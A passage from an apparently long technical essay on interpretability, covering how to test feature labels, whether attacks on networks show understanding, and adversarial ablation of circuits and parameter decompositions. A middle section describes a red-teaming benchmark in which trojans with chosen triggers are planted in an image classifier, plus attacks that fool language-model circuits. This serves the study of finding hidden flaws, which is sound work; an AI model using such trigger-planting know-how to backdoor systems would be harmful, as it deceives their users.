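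Stability therefore does not establish whether a label is accurate. A feature with an accurate label may drop out because it was close to the cutoff. Ladner and Althoff point out that a replacement network with the same features active on every input would have perfect overlap but reveal nothing about the model. A feature that detects the word "the" would also survive most paraphrases, even if its label were wrong.

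Features can have unstable activations without being arbitrary. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained sparse autoencoders of many sizes on two embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for search and comparison. About 70% of the features in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features had matches in every larger one. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. Peng and colleagues take this as evidence that such models build their representations from a common set of basic features. However, a feature that appears in every autoencoder can still have the wrong label.

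### Wrong label, several meanings or misperception

Suppose that a feature labeled "French text" fires on an English sentence. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The label is wrong. The feature may respond to accented letters, which are common in French.
- The feature has several meanings, perhaps French and cooking, and the label covers only one of them.
- The model has misperceived the sentence. It is processing the English words as if they were French, and the feature correctly reflects this.

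In the first case, the researcher should replace the label, and in the second, extend it. In the third, the label is wrong about the text but may correctly describe how the model represents it.

The feature's activation is high in all three cases, so it can't distinguish them. We have to look at what the model does with the sentence. If it has taken the sentence for French, it should give French words a high probability of coming next. If it continues in ordinary English, misperception is a poor explanation.

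The next step is to remove the feature's contribution and run the rest of the model again:

$$h' = h - z_i\,d_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the feature's activation and $d_i$ is its column of decoder weights. Suppose the model gives French words a total probability of 60% after the English sentence, and this falls to 3% when we remove the feature. Then the feature was helping to cause the mistake. If the probability stays at 60%, the model still makes the mistake, but it doesn't depend on this feature to make it.

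Removing the feature from ordinary French text as well helps to separate a wrong label from several meanings. In the simplest version of each case, we would expect these results:

| Explanation | What the model predicts after the English sentence | Effect of removal there | Effect of removal on French text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label (accented letters) | English | Fewer accented words | Fewer accented words, and no effect where the feature is silent |
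| Several meanings (French and cooking) | English | Fewer cooking words | Fewer French words |
| Misperception | French | Fewer French words | Fewer French words |

More than one of the three explanations can apply to the same feature. For example, a feature can have several meanings and also contribute to a misperception. If the false alarms have nothing in common and removing the feature hardly changes the predictions, interference from many overlapping features may be a better explanation than any of the three.

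The behavior we measure must also depend on the concept rather than on a cue. Ma and colleagues make this point about features that respond to "wait". Strengthening such a feature may make the model write "wait" more often and so appear more reflective, but this doesn't show that the feature represents reflection. A better test would be whether the model corrects an error it would otherwise have left.

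Their steering experiment is inconclusive. They added three of the candidate features to Gemma 3 12B, each at twice its highest observed activation. Accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%, and accuracy on competition mathematics fell for two of the three features. Steering that strong could damage the model's answers whatever the feature meant. Removing a feature's natural activation on the texts where it misfired would be more informative.

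Li and colleagues have some evidence against misperception in their attacks. They had the model complete "The previous sentence is about" for altered texts, and the completions rarely reflected the inserted words. If the model had misread a business headline as being about something else, we would expect the summary to change. But they read the examples informally, and a summary could leave out a detail that the model had misperceived.

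The synonym tests suggest the opposite for some inputs, since GPT-2's own prediction changed on 21% of the one-word swaps. If the features had stayed the same, they would not have reflected this change. However, we can't attribute a particular share of the lost overlap to these changed predictions, because Ladner and Althoff measured the predictions on real sentences and the overlap at the worst points the search found.

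Misperception could also excuse every false alarm, so a researcher who appeals to it should restate the claim in a form that can fail. For the French feature, the revised claim might be that it fires only when the model treats the text as French. If $p(x)$ is the total probability that the model gives to French words after text $x$, the search becomes

$$\max_{x \in X} a(x) \ \text{ subject to } p(x) \le 0.01$$

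where $a(x)$ is the feature's activation, as before. A text that activates the feature strongly under this condition would refute the revised claim too, and no human judge would have to decide whether the text is French.

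## Does being able to fool a network show that its mechanism is understood?

Some researchers have used a theory of how a network works to fool it, and have offered their success as evidence that they understand the network. The value of this evidence depends on what they predicted and on how easily the network would have failed anyway, since attacks made without such a theory also fool networks.

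An input fools a network if it makes the network give the wrong answer for its task. This doesn't refute a claim about the network's mechanism unless the network also behaves differently than it would if the claim were true. For example, a network that relies on a crude shortcut should give wrong answers wherever the shortcut fails, so those wrong answers support the claim that it relies on the shortcut.

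### Casper's proposal and benchmark

Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, argued in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a 2023 series of online posts, that researchers should judge interpretability tools by how useful they are in practical tasks. He listed three ways a tool can be useful. It can help people predict how a network will handle interesting inputs, which includes designing adversarial ones. It can help them control the network by changing its parameters. It can also help them replace the network with a simpler system reverse-engineered from it.

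On this view, a successful attack is evidence that a tool is useful in practice, but it doesn't prove that the explanation behind the attack is true.

In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries Are Interpretability Tools*, Casper and Nadeau (2022) had already proposed using attacks to find which features a network wrongly associates with an answer. Their attacks change recognizable features of an image instead of adding faint noise. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues then built a benchmark to compare this method with others.

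They planted 12 trojans in ResNet50, an image classifier. A trojan is a deliberate flaw that makes a network give a chosen wrong answer when a certain trigger is present. For example, they relabeled training photographs that happened to contain a fork as "cicada", and the trained network made the same mistake on about 31% of new images with forks. Other triggers were small pasted pictures, such as a smiley, or changes to the style of the whole image, such as a jelly bean texture.

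Nine methods generated images that were meant to reveal the triggers, without using any photographs that contained them. For each method, 100 people looked at the images and tried to pick each trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best method, Casper and Nadeau's, people picked the right trigger 47% of the time on average. Its results ranged from 99% for a sandwich to 1% for a jaguar pattern. On the fork, it reached 98%, while a new variant of it reached 1%. When people saw the images from all nine methods, they averaged 49%, which is not a significant improvement.

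Casper and colleagues warn that planted flaws may be much easier to find than real ones, because a trojan usually creates a strong association between the trigger and the answer. They also say it is unclear how much failing the benchmark should count against a tool.

More importantly for our question, the benchmark tests whether people can identify what triggers a wrong answer, not whether they know how the network produces it. The best method adjusted an image generator's settings until the classifier gave the chosen answer. Someone who looks at the resulting image and picks "fork" has learned that forks make the classifier answer "cicada", but nothing about which units and weights are responsible.

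Looking at internal neurons helped less. When a program generated images to excite the ten internal neurons that most raised the score for the wrong answer, people found the trigger 12% or 24% of the time, depending on how the program represented the images. When it generated images to excite the output for the wrong answer, they found the trigger 12% or 37% of the time.

### Copy-and-paste attacks

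Earlier researchers had designed attacks by hand from explanations of a network's parts. In 2019, Shan Carter and colleagues used maps of the visual patterns a classifier responds to, called activation atlases, to predict that pasting certain pictures into a photograph would change how the classifier labeled it.

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, based similar attacks on logical formulas. For each neuron, a program combined labeled concepts using AND, OR and NOT, and kept the formula that best matched the neuron's activity on a set of examples. The weights between the neuron and the outputs show which answers the neuron makes more likely, so adding something that satisfies the formula to an input should push the network towards those answers.

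One of their networks reads two sentences and judges whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. It has a neuron that is active when the first sentence contains the word "man" and the second does not, among other conditions. The neuron's weights raise the score for "contradiction". "A person is cooking" follows from "A man is cooking", but the pair meets these conditions, so we expect the neuron to push the network towards "contradiction".

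Predicting which wrong answer will become more likely is more informative than predicting only that an input will cause an error. But the attack can succeed even if the explanation is wrong. When Mu and Andreas allowed only one concept per formula, their program labeled a neuron in a scene classifier "bullring". With ten concepts, the formula included tennis courts, baseball fields and several other sports grounds, but excluded football fields.

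Someone who believed the first label, "bullring", could paste a bullring into a photograph and change the classifier's scores as predicted, because bullrings do excite the neuron. That success wouldn't show that the label was too narrow. A tennis court would be a better test, because the neuron shouldn't respond to it if the label is right.

Even the longer formula matches the neuron's activity poorly. Its overlap with that activity is 0.17, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.05 for "bullring". An attack can therefore work even when the explanation covers only a small part of what a neuron does.

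An attack can also work without an explanation of any neuron. One of the methods in Casper and colleagues' benchmark automates copy-and-paste attacks. It optimizes a patch that fools the classifier, then looks for natural pictures that produce similar activations and keeps the ones that fool the classifier best. The method reproduced some attacks that earlier researchers had found by hand. Those attacks are therefore weak evidence for the explanations that first led researchers to them, unless the explanations also yielded predictions that a search would not.

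Natural pictures do make it easier to tell what fooled the network. An optimized patch may look like a fork to people but fool the network through some other pattern that they don't notice. If an ordinary photograph of a fork has the same effect, the fork is more likely to be responsible.

### Test sentences for the indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. The explanation involves 26 attention heads in seven groups. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes two of these groups: "name-mover" heads, which produce the right name, and "S-inhibition" heads, which suppress the wrong one.

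To design a misleading sentence, we need to know how the model selects which name to suppress. Suppose it suppresses John because his name has appeared twice. If we insert "Mary was tired" before the final clause, both names appear twice, so the model should answer "John" more often. If we insert "John was tired" instead, John appears three times and Mary only once, so the task should be no harder.

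The second insertion, a sentence of the same form and length, is a control. If both insertions cause equally many errors, the extra text is probably the cause, not the repetition of Mary's name.

We also need to know how often the model fails on ordinary sentences. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, GPT-2 small answered 79.7% of ordinary prompts correctly. Since it failed on about one in five, anyone could collect dozens of failures without understanding the circuit, and a few designed sentences that fool the model would prove very little. Designed sentences are evidence of understanding only if the model fails on them more often than on their controls.

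Even a large difference would support only the part of the explanation that the attack uses. Wang and colleagues found that their checks supported the 26-head explanation but also pointed to gaps in it. Misleading the model with repeated names would not fill those gaps, because it tests only one step of the explanation.

### How the bracket circuit works

Gao and colleagues' attack on a language model trained on Python code is based on a much more detailed explanation. The model has to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. One attention head averages a signal that marks opening brackets, and a second head compares the average with a threshold (see the opening section).

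Gao and colleagues first used a pruning program and examples of the task to search for the smallest set of the model's units that could do the task with all other units frozen at their average activations. They then spent about a day reading the connections among the remaining units. This second step relied heavily on the weights, but the units had been selected using data.

The circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the description have another 1,217, so the circuit would be hard to trace without such data. The claim that it averages brackets is therefore only partly derived from the weights.

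The averaging follows from the way attention works. An attention head gives each token $i$ a score $s_i$ and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

In the first head, the scores are almost the same for every token, so each of $n$ tokens gets a weight of about $1/n$. If the bracket signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, a text with $k$ opening brackets gives an output of

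$$m = \frac{k}{n}$$

The second head turns this average into a yes-or-no decision. It has an attention sink, a fixed score that competes with the tokens for attention. If we simplify the head to one token with score $s$ and a sink with score $c$, the token's share of the attention is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c - s}}$$

The score $s$ rises with the average $m$. The token gets about 2% of the attention when $s$ is 4 below the sink's score, and about 98% when $s$ is 4 above it. A fairly small change in $m$ can therefore switch the head from nearly off to nearly on, which makes the model close the list with two brackets.

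Gao and colleagues note that the circuit's depth signal takes one value outside lists, another inside flat lists and a third inside nested lists. This explains why "nesting depth" looked like a good label for it.

### Two predicted failures

Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is an average of 0.16. The table compares two claims about the circuit, that it averages brackets and that it counts nesting depth:

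| Input | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | If it averages | If it counts depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket | One bracket |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets | Two brackets |
| Long nested list | 2 | 100 | 0.02 | One bracket | Two brackets |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | Two brackets | One bracket |

The two claims lead to the same predictions for the short lists but different predictions for the last two inputs. Gao and colleagues tested both kinds of input where the predictions differ, and both times the model behaved as the averaging claim predicts. The long-list failure also occurred in the unpruned model, so pruning didn't cause it.

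They also found that the model's failures during the long-list attack closely followed the activation of the channel that stores the average. According to the averaging claim, this activation should halve whenever the text doubles in length without any new brackets. This is better evidence than the wrong answers alone, because many faults could make a model fail on long lists, but few would make this channel's activation shrink in step with the errors.

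The evidence therefore favors the claim that the model averages rather than counts depth, but this claim is a simplification. A later layer also writes to the channel that stores the average, and Gao and colleagues treated this contribution as redundant. To check, they replaced it with a linear function of the first head's contribution. The model's loss on ordinary code rose by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the later contribution to zero. The later contribution is mostly redundant on ordinary code, but predicting the activation exactly on an unusual input may still require it.

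The long-list attack also fooled ordinary dense models, in which most weights are nonzero, when they were about as capable as the sparse model. Gao and colleagues conclude that the weakness isn't unique to sparse models, which seems right. But the result is only weak evidence that the dense models also average brackets, because any mechanism that loses information about early tokens in a long text would fail in the same way. The evidence would be stronger if the comment attack also worked on the dense models and if some activation inside them fell in proportion to length.

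The transferred attack also fooled the dense models without requiring anyone to read their mechanisms, since it came from a circuit in a different network.

### Which predictions are evidence of understanding

Blind attacks often succeed, as the digit classifiers, image models and sparse autoencoders in earlier sections show. To judge how much a successful attack supports an explanation, we can compare the probability of the result if the explanation is true with its probability if the explanation is false:

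$$\frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{explanation true})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{explanation false})}$$

Suppose that changes of a certain size make a digit classifier go wrong 90% of the time, whatever the attacker believes about it. If an explanation predicts an error with 99% probability, seeing one is only weak evidence for the explanation, because the likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.9, or 1.1. If the explanation instead predicts a particular wrong digit with 99% probability, and all nine wrong digits would otherwise be equally likely, seeing that digit gives a ratio of 0.99/0.1, or 9.9. (Real classifiers confuse some digits more often than others, so the true ratio depends on the digit.) This is why it matters that the eigenvector masks pushed images towards the digit the attacker had chosen.

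The bracket task has only two answers, so a wrong answer on a flat list must be a double bracket, and predicting the direction of that error adds no evidence beyond predicting the error itself. But the two attacks cause opposite errors, which are harder to explain if the model isn't averaging. For example, a model that falls back on a single bracket whenever the text looks strange would fail on the long list but not on the flat list after the comment.

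Predicting the size of an effect is a stricter test. With a threshold of 0.16, a list with two opening brackets should get a double bracket at up to 12 tokens and a single bracket from 13. Adding a second inner list makes three opening brackets and should raise the limit to 18 tokens, although the nesting depth is still two. Someone could estimate the threshold from lists with two opening brackets, then use it to predict the limit for three. A blind search might find the same failures, but it wouldn't give a reason to expect the limit to rise by half.

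An explanation should also predict which inputs will not fool the model. If stray brackets in a comment mislead the model by raising an average, then adding enough ordinary words to the comment should fix the error. In our example, 20 more tokens would lower the average from 3/15, or 0.20, to 3/35, or about 0.09, and the model should close the flat list correctly again. If brackets in comments simply confuse the model, we have no reason to expect the extra words to help.

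We can also combine the two attacks. A nested list of 100 tokens with two opening brackets has an average of 0.02, so the model closes it wrongly. Adding 17 stray brackets in a comment raises the average to 19/117, which is just over 0.16, and should restore the right answer. If two disturbances that each fool the model do cancel out, the model is very likely averaging, or doing something very close to it.

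In Gao and colleagues' description, the signal responds to opening brackets, and nothing subtracts a bracket once its list is closed. Several complete lists earlier in a program should therefore also raise the average, just as stray brackets do. If the model still closes a later flat list correctly, the description is missing something.

A fair score counts both predictions that an input will fool the network and predictions that it won't. Suppose a researcher uses an explanation to pick 50 inputs that should fool a network and 50 similar ones that should not. If 45 of the first group and 5 of the second fool it, the explanation has separated the groups well. If 45 and 44 fool it, the explanation has barely separated them, even though the attack succeeded just as often. The researcher should also write down the predictions before running the network, because it is easy to find a reason for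 a failure afterwards.

### Understanding without an attack

Requiring every good explanation to produce an attack would rule out explanations of networks that do their task correctly. If a network's task is to multiply two numbers and its output is exactly $x_1x_2$, a researcher who reads this formula from the weights understands the network completely, but no input will make it multiply wrongly. The researcher can still show this understanding by predicting that (2, 3) gives 6 and (−5, 400) gives −2,000.

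Researchers are also likely to find attacks more easily from explanations of crude mechanisms than from explanations of good ones. In Mu and Andreas' sentence network, the better a formula described a neuron, the less accurate the network was when that neuron was active, with a correlation of −0.60. They think this is because the rules available to their program, such as the presence of a word, are too crude for the task, so a neuron that follows one closely is relying on a shortcut. In their scene classifier, where the concepts were more relevant to the task, the correlation was +0.31. If researchers scored explanations only by successful attacks, they would favor explanations of shortcuts.

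Casper's proposal avoids this problem because attacks are only one of his tests. A researcher who can replace part of a network with a short program has strong evidence of understanding it, even if the program and the network never make a mistake. He also thinks that checking whether a network fits a hypothesis is relatively easy, and that coming up with the hypothesis is the hard part. Gao and colleagues' work fits this view. They spent about a day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, in two models they had trained to be easy to read.

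When an explanation predicts a failure and the network answers correctly, the explanation needs to be revised. Gao and colleagues also studied how a model closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. One internal signal marks opening quotes, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head finds the marked quotes and copies the second signal, which determines the closing quote.

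Suppose the code contains a complete single-quoted string followed by an unfinished double-quoted one. If the head attends equally to both opening quotes and their signals are +1 and −1, it copies their average, 0, which favors neither closing quote. So this simple version of the explanation predicts that the model will often choose the wrong closing quote.

If the model closes the string correctly, the obvious way to revise the explanation is to say that recent quotes get more weight. Gao and colleagues found that some attention signals in their models grow steadily through the text, which makes the model attend more to recent tokens. With weights of 0.9 for the recent double quote and 0.1 for the earlier single one, the copied signal would be 0.8, which clearly favors a double quote. The revised explanation can also be tested, because it predicts that the model will become less certain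 as the two opening quotes get closer together.

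## Should the search attack the network's parts as well as its inputs?

Explanations of a mechanism often include the claim that only certain parts of the network matter on a given input. One can test this by keeping the input fixed and searching for the damage to the other parts that changes the output most. This search tests a different claim from the searches over inputs described so far.

### What it means for a part not to matter

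Suppose that a network's score on some input is the sum of contributions from four parts:

$$2 + 4 - 4 + 0.1 = 2.1$$

A researcher claims that the first part alone determines the score to within 0.2. Removing the other three parts together leaves a score of 2, which is within 0.2 of the original score. But removing only the third part raises the score to 6.1. The second and third parts both matter, but their effects cancel, so removing them together hid this.

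A stricter test allows any combination of removals, including partial ones. Let $m_c$ be a number that multiplies part $c$, so that 1 keeps the part, 0 removes it and 0.5 halves it. The full list of these numbers, $m$, is called a mask. The claim then becomes

$$|f(x; m) - f(x)| \le e \quad \text{for every } m \text{ that keeps the important parts at } 1$$

The input $x$ is fixed, and the claim must now hold for every mask that leaves the important parts alone. A counterexample is such a mask that changes the output by more than $e$.

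A damaging mask refutes less than a damaging input does. When an input breaks a claim, the original network itself produces the unexpected output. Masking changes the network, so the masked network's output isn't one the original would produce on that input. It shows only that the original's output depended on parts that someone had dismissed.

### Random ablations

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, was an early systematic test of claims like this. The researcher states a hypothesis about which activations matter and which facts about the input each one depends on. A program then replaces each activation with its value on another input, chosen at random from those that are equivalent under the hypothesis. For an activation that supposedly doesn't matter, the replacement can come from any input. If the hypothesis is right, the network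 should still do its task about as well as before.

The result is an average over many random replacements, so it can look good even if a few replacements would do great damage. Errors can also cancel, as in the sum above, so a false hypothesis may pass.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, applied random ablation to weights. They split each of a network's weight tables into simple pieces called subcomponents:

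$$W \approx \sum_c u_c\, v_c^\top$$

Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix that measures how far the incoming activations point along one direction, $v_c$, and adds that amount of another direction, $u_c$, to the output. There can be more subcomponents than the weight matrix has rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms in superposition.

The subcomponents should add up to the original weights, and as few as possible should matter on any one input. Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, a plain-language account of the later work, uses the fact that Paris is the capital of France as an example. If some weights store this fact, removing them on text that doesn't need the fact shouldn't change the output.

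For each input, small additional networks predict a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent. The mask is then

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays intact. With importance 0.8, its mask can be anywhere from 0.8 to 1, and with importance 0, anywhere from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the importances so that the randomly masked network gives the same output as the original. A penalty on high importances prevents the trivial solution of calling everything important.

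This method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks. It relies on every combination of ablations having some chance of being drawn, but in a large network the damaging combinations can be far too rare for random sampling to find. If the supposedly idle parts are like the 10,000 small terms in the earlier example, half contributing 0.01 and half −0.01, random masks typically change the total by about 0.3, while a mask that removes only the negative parts changes it by 50.

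### Choosing the worst mask

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) replaces some of the random draws with an attack. The team, based mainly at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the method adversarial parameter decomposition. It uses the same formula for the mask, but adjusts the numbers $r_c$ by projected gradient ascent, which keeps them between 0 and 1, to make the masked network's output as different as possible from the original's. The formula prevents the attack from masking a subcomponent with importance 1.

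Training gives equal weight to random masks and masks found by the attack. The random masks keep training from stalling early and from focusing too much on the worst cases. The program takes three attack steps on each batch of text and carries the resulting $r_c$ over to the next batch, which takes less compute than starting again. The part of the original weights that the subcomponents don't capture forms a remainder, which always has importance 0. The attack can mask the remainder too, which prevents useful computation from ending up there.

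One larger network now predicts the importances for all subcomponents. By a rough count from its published dimensions, it has 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the language model it is used to explain. It learns from data, so claims about which parts matter come from data as well as from the weights. The claims are no harder to test, because the attack works the same way wherever the importances came from.

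Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight tables, not counting those for looking up and predicting tokens, into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these were in use after training, and on average 205 had an importance above zero at each position in a text.

Under random masks, the decomposition looks fairly good, with the model's prediction loss rising from 2.71 to 2.84. Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above zero gives a loss of 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12% of its training.

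To attack the finished decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues started with fresh masks and took many more steps. They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every token the same probability and grows as their predictions move apart:

| Attack steps | Divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

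If the original model gives the next token a probability of 100%, a KL divergence of 0.83, as usually defined, means that the masked model gives that token a probability of about 44%, and a divergence of 3.84 means about 2%. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the masked model is therefore much worse than that uniform model, because it gives high probability to the wrong tokens.

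The claim that "only the parts marked as important matter" is clearly false for this model as a universal claim. The attack changed only parts that the importance network had marked as at least partly removable, and it destroyed the output. Tests with random masks showed little sign of this. Bushnaq and colleagues also report that attacks could make decompositions trained without an adversary perform worse than random, so they added one to the training.

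### Six parts or 150

The attack is easier to interpret on a single sentence. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that would preserve this prediction. They kept the subcomponents fixed and optimized only their importances, once with an attack on the masks and once without.

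Without the attack, they ended up with just six subcomponents, which form two simple pathways. One carries information about being female from "princess" to the position of "lost", where the model makes its prediction. The other responds to the verb "lost" and makes object pronouns more likely. With the attack, they ended up with 150. The table gives the probability of "her" under three kinds of mask:

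| Account | Importances used as the mask | Random masks | Worst mask found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six subcomponents | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-part account passes the first two tests easily, but it gives "her" a higher probability than the whole model does, which is a reason to doubt it. If the other subcomponents did nothing, removing them would leave the probability at about 0.586. The increase suggests that some of them support other words. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the six subcomponents can produce "her" but can't suppress the pathways that favor other continuations.

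These six parts are enough to predict "her" when the rest are removed, but the rest still matter, because keeping some of them and removing others makes the network give "her" almost no probability.

Random masks are a poor substitute for the attack here too. When Goodfire's researchers used random masks to prune on the same sentence, they were left with 14 subcomponents, and the worst mask still reduced the probability of "her" to below 0.0005.

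The 150-part account is better but also incomplete, since the worst mask lowers the probability from 0.586 to 0.443. For the matching account of "The prince lost his crown", which has 160 subcomponents, the attack lowered the probability of "his" from 0.512 to 0.383 in four steps, and a longer attack might lower it further.

The attack might find parts that the model uses, or only ways to break an artificial network. A third example, on closing an angle bracket, helps to show which, because the researchers also ablated the intact model. After "< u , v", the intact model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing the selected attention outputs in the second of its four layers reduced this to 0.015, so the model does depend on them.

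Bushnaq and colleagues then removed the same attention outputs from their 158-part account of the prediction. Under attacked masks, the probability fell to 0.021, similar to the result in the intact model. When they used the importances directly as the mask, the probability stayed at about 1. Someone using only this simpler test would have wrongly concluded that a crucial step was unnecessary.

Bushnaq and colleagues think many published circuits probably have the same defect, because researchers usually find circuits by masking parts without an adversary. Their direct evidence comes from a few short prompts in one small model, so we don't know how large the defect is elsewhere. But the reasoning applies wherever parts can cancel, including in Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit. Their pruning program froze all the other units at their average activations, so it tested only one way of removing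 them.

### Is complete robustness desirable?

Bushnaq and colleagues want explanations of single texts to combine into explanations of the whole model, so they ask for robustness to combinations of ablations. They illustrate this with a fake decomposition that works like a lookup table. It has a separate component for every training text, which reproduces the model's output on that text and has importance 1 there and 0 everywhere else. If we test each text by removing all its unimportant components together, the decomposition reproduces the model's output perfectly, although it contains no information about how the model works. It fails when a mask leaves some of the unimportant components on, because they interfere.

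This is a good argument for testing combinations, but not for testing the worst ones, because random masks also switch on the other components. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number in use hardly changed. They report the same pattern with the 2025 method, which uses only random masks. The case for an attack rests more on cancellation and on results like those for "princess".

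However, they don't think a decomposition should have to withstand every mask. In a network with superposition, the circuits that an input doesn't use still add a little noise to the output, and an attacker can stop this noise from canceling by removing only the circuits whose noise is negative. If we required robustness to this attack, we would have to call nearly every circuit important on every input, and the description would no longer be short.

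Bushnaq and colleagues suggest asking which ablations somebody might carry out in practice. For example, an engineer erasing a model's knowledge of biology might remove the subcomponents that matter on biology texts. That choice is very unlikely to match the noise on a text about football. If it did, the edited model would misbehave on that one text and work normally on the others. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that the unused circuits are slightly involved in the computation, so a description that omits them is only mostly faithful. They think the shorter description is usually worth this loss of faithfulness.

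This is reasonable, but it weakens the original claim from "the other parts don't matter" to something like "removing the other parts changes little, unless someone tailors the removal to this text". A researcher can make this weaker claim as long as they state the permitted masks before the attack, just as they must state the domain of a claim about inputs.

A number of attack steps isn't a good way to state the limit, because "robust to 20 steps" applies only to one search program at one step size. A better program might do in 20 steps what this one did in 160. Bushnaq and colleagues call their own attack relatively primitive and expect that others can improve it.

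The noise argument also explains the largest divergences less well than it first appears. To stop the attack from exploiting noise in single texts, Bushnaq and colleagues made it use the same $r_c$ for a subcomponent across all 128 texts in a batch. Consider again the 10,000 parts that each contribute 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker can choose a separate mask for each text, the total changes by about 50. If the signs vary independently between texts and one mask has to serve all 128, the best average change is only about 3.5:

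$$\frac{0.01 \times 10{,}000}{2} \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi \times 128}} \approx 3.5$$

This is still about 12 times the effect of a typical random mask, so sharing doesn't remove the problem entirely. Errors can also grow across a real model's several layers. But sharing removes most of what an attacker can gain from unrelated noise, and the divergence still reached 40.2, so the decomposition probably has systematic faults as well. Bushnaq and colleagues seem to accept this, since they list the lack of robustness as a limitation and suspect that much more robustness is achievable.

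Testing a mask on new texts would help to show whether it exploits a systematic fault or noise in the 128 texts used to find it. The fault is systematic if the mask does about as much damage on the new texts, whereas a fall in divergence to the level of random masks means the mask was tuned to noise.

Since we want explanations to combine, a better limit than a number of steps may be to permit only masks that switch on whole sets of subcomponents taken from other texts. Suppose that one set of subcomponents explains the model's output on text A and another explains its output on text B. For the explanations to combine, the model must still give the right output on A when the subcomponents for B are present too. Masks limited in this way are hard to tune to the noise on A, and any failure among them would show that two explanations can't be combined. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly propose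 concentrating the attack on sums of subcomponents that matter elsewhere in the same batch.

### Searching over inputs and parts together

Researchers have also combined ablation with a search for inputs on which a circuit fails. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso replaced the activations outside each of three published circuits with activations from other inputs, then searched for the inputs on which this changed the model's output most. The circuits for identifying indirect objects and for completing code documentation failed badly on some ordinary examples of their own tasks. Averaging over all examples had hidden these failures.

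The methods differ in what they sample and what they search:

| Method | Inputs | Parts said not to matter |
|---|---|---|
| Causal scrubbing | Sampled from data | Replaced at random |
| Adversarial circuit evaluation | Worst ones found | Replaced with activations from other inputs |
| Stochastic parameter decomposition | Sampled from data | Reduced at random |
| Adversarial parameter decomposition | Sampled from data | Reduced in the worst way found |

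Each kind of search can find faults that the other can't. For example, someone might claim that the second term doesn't matter in the network from the opening section, $x_1x_2 + 0.01x_3^2$. On an input with $x_3 = 1$, no mask on that term can change the output by more than 0.01, so attacking the parts there finds nothing wrong. Only a search over inputs leads to $x_3 = 10$, where the term contributes 1.

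Now take a network that computes

$$x_1x_2 + 5x_3 - 5x_3$$

in three separate parts. The description "it multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$" is exact on every input, so a search over inputs will never refute it. But at $x_3 = 2$, removing only the last part raises the output by 10. Someone who just wants to predict the network's behavior can ignore the two canceling parts. Someone who deletes the last part because it seems idle will break the network.

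The "princess" example shows the same difference in a real model. When Bushnaq and colleagues changed "princess" to "lady", the same six subcomponents still predicted "her". This change made the six-part account look more general, but an attack on the masks showed that it was badly incomplete.

A joint search varies both at once:

$$\max_{x \in X}\ \max_{m}\ D\big(f(x),\, f(x; m)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the divergence between the two outputs, and each $m_c$ stays between 1 and the importance predicted for $x$. In a language model, the program could alternate between swapping tokens in the text and taking gradient steps on the mask. It would have to recompute the importances after every swap, because a part that doesn't matter in one sentence may be essential in another.

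Searching over text and masks together would test the importance network much more severely than attacking the masks on ordinary text. The importance network learned from ordinary text which parts the model needs, so we should expect its worst mistakes on text unlike its training data. If the joint search finds a failure, the researcher can hold the text fixed and restore the masked parts one group at a time to find which ones the importance network wrongly marked as unimportant.

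## Does an unnatural input count against the claim?

A search for counterexamples often produces an image of static or a string of gibberish. Some people would count such an input against a mechanism claim just as they would any other counterexample. Others would ignore it because it has little to do with the mechanism's normal operating conditions. Still others would check whether it falls inside the domain the researcher stated before the search.

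### The case for counting every input

A researcher who reads a claim from the weights alone has used no data, so their evidence doesn't separate natural inputs from unnatural ones. In the $x_1x_2$ example, the algebra is the same at $x_3 = 10$ as at $x_3 = 1$. If the researcher responds to a failure by limiting the claim to natural inputs, they have to say which inputs are natural, usually by pointing to a dataset. The claim then loses the wide coverage that made reading the weights attractive.

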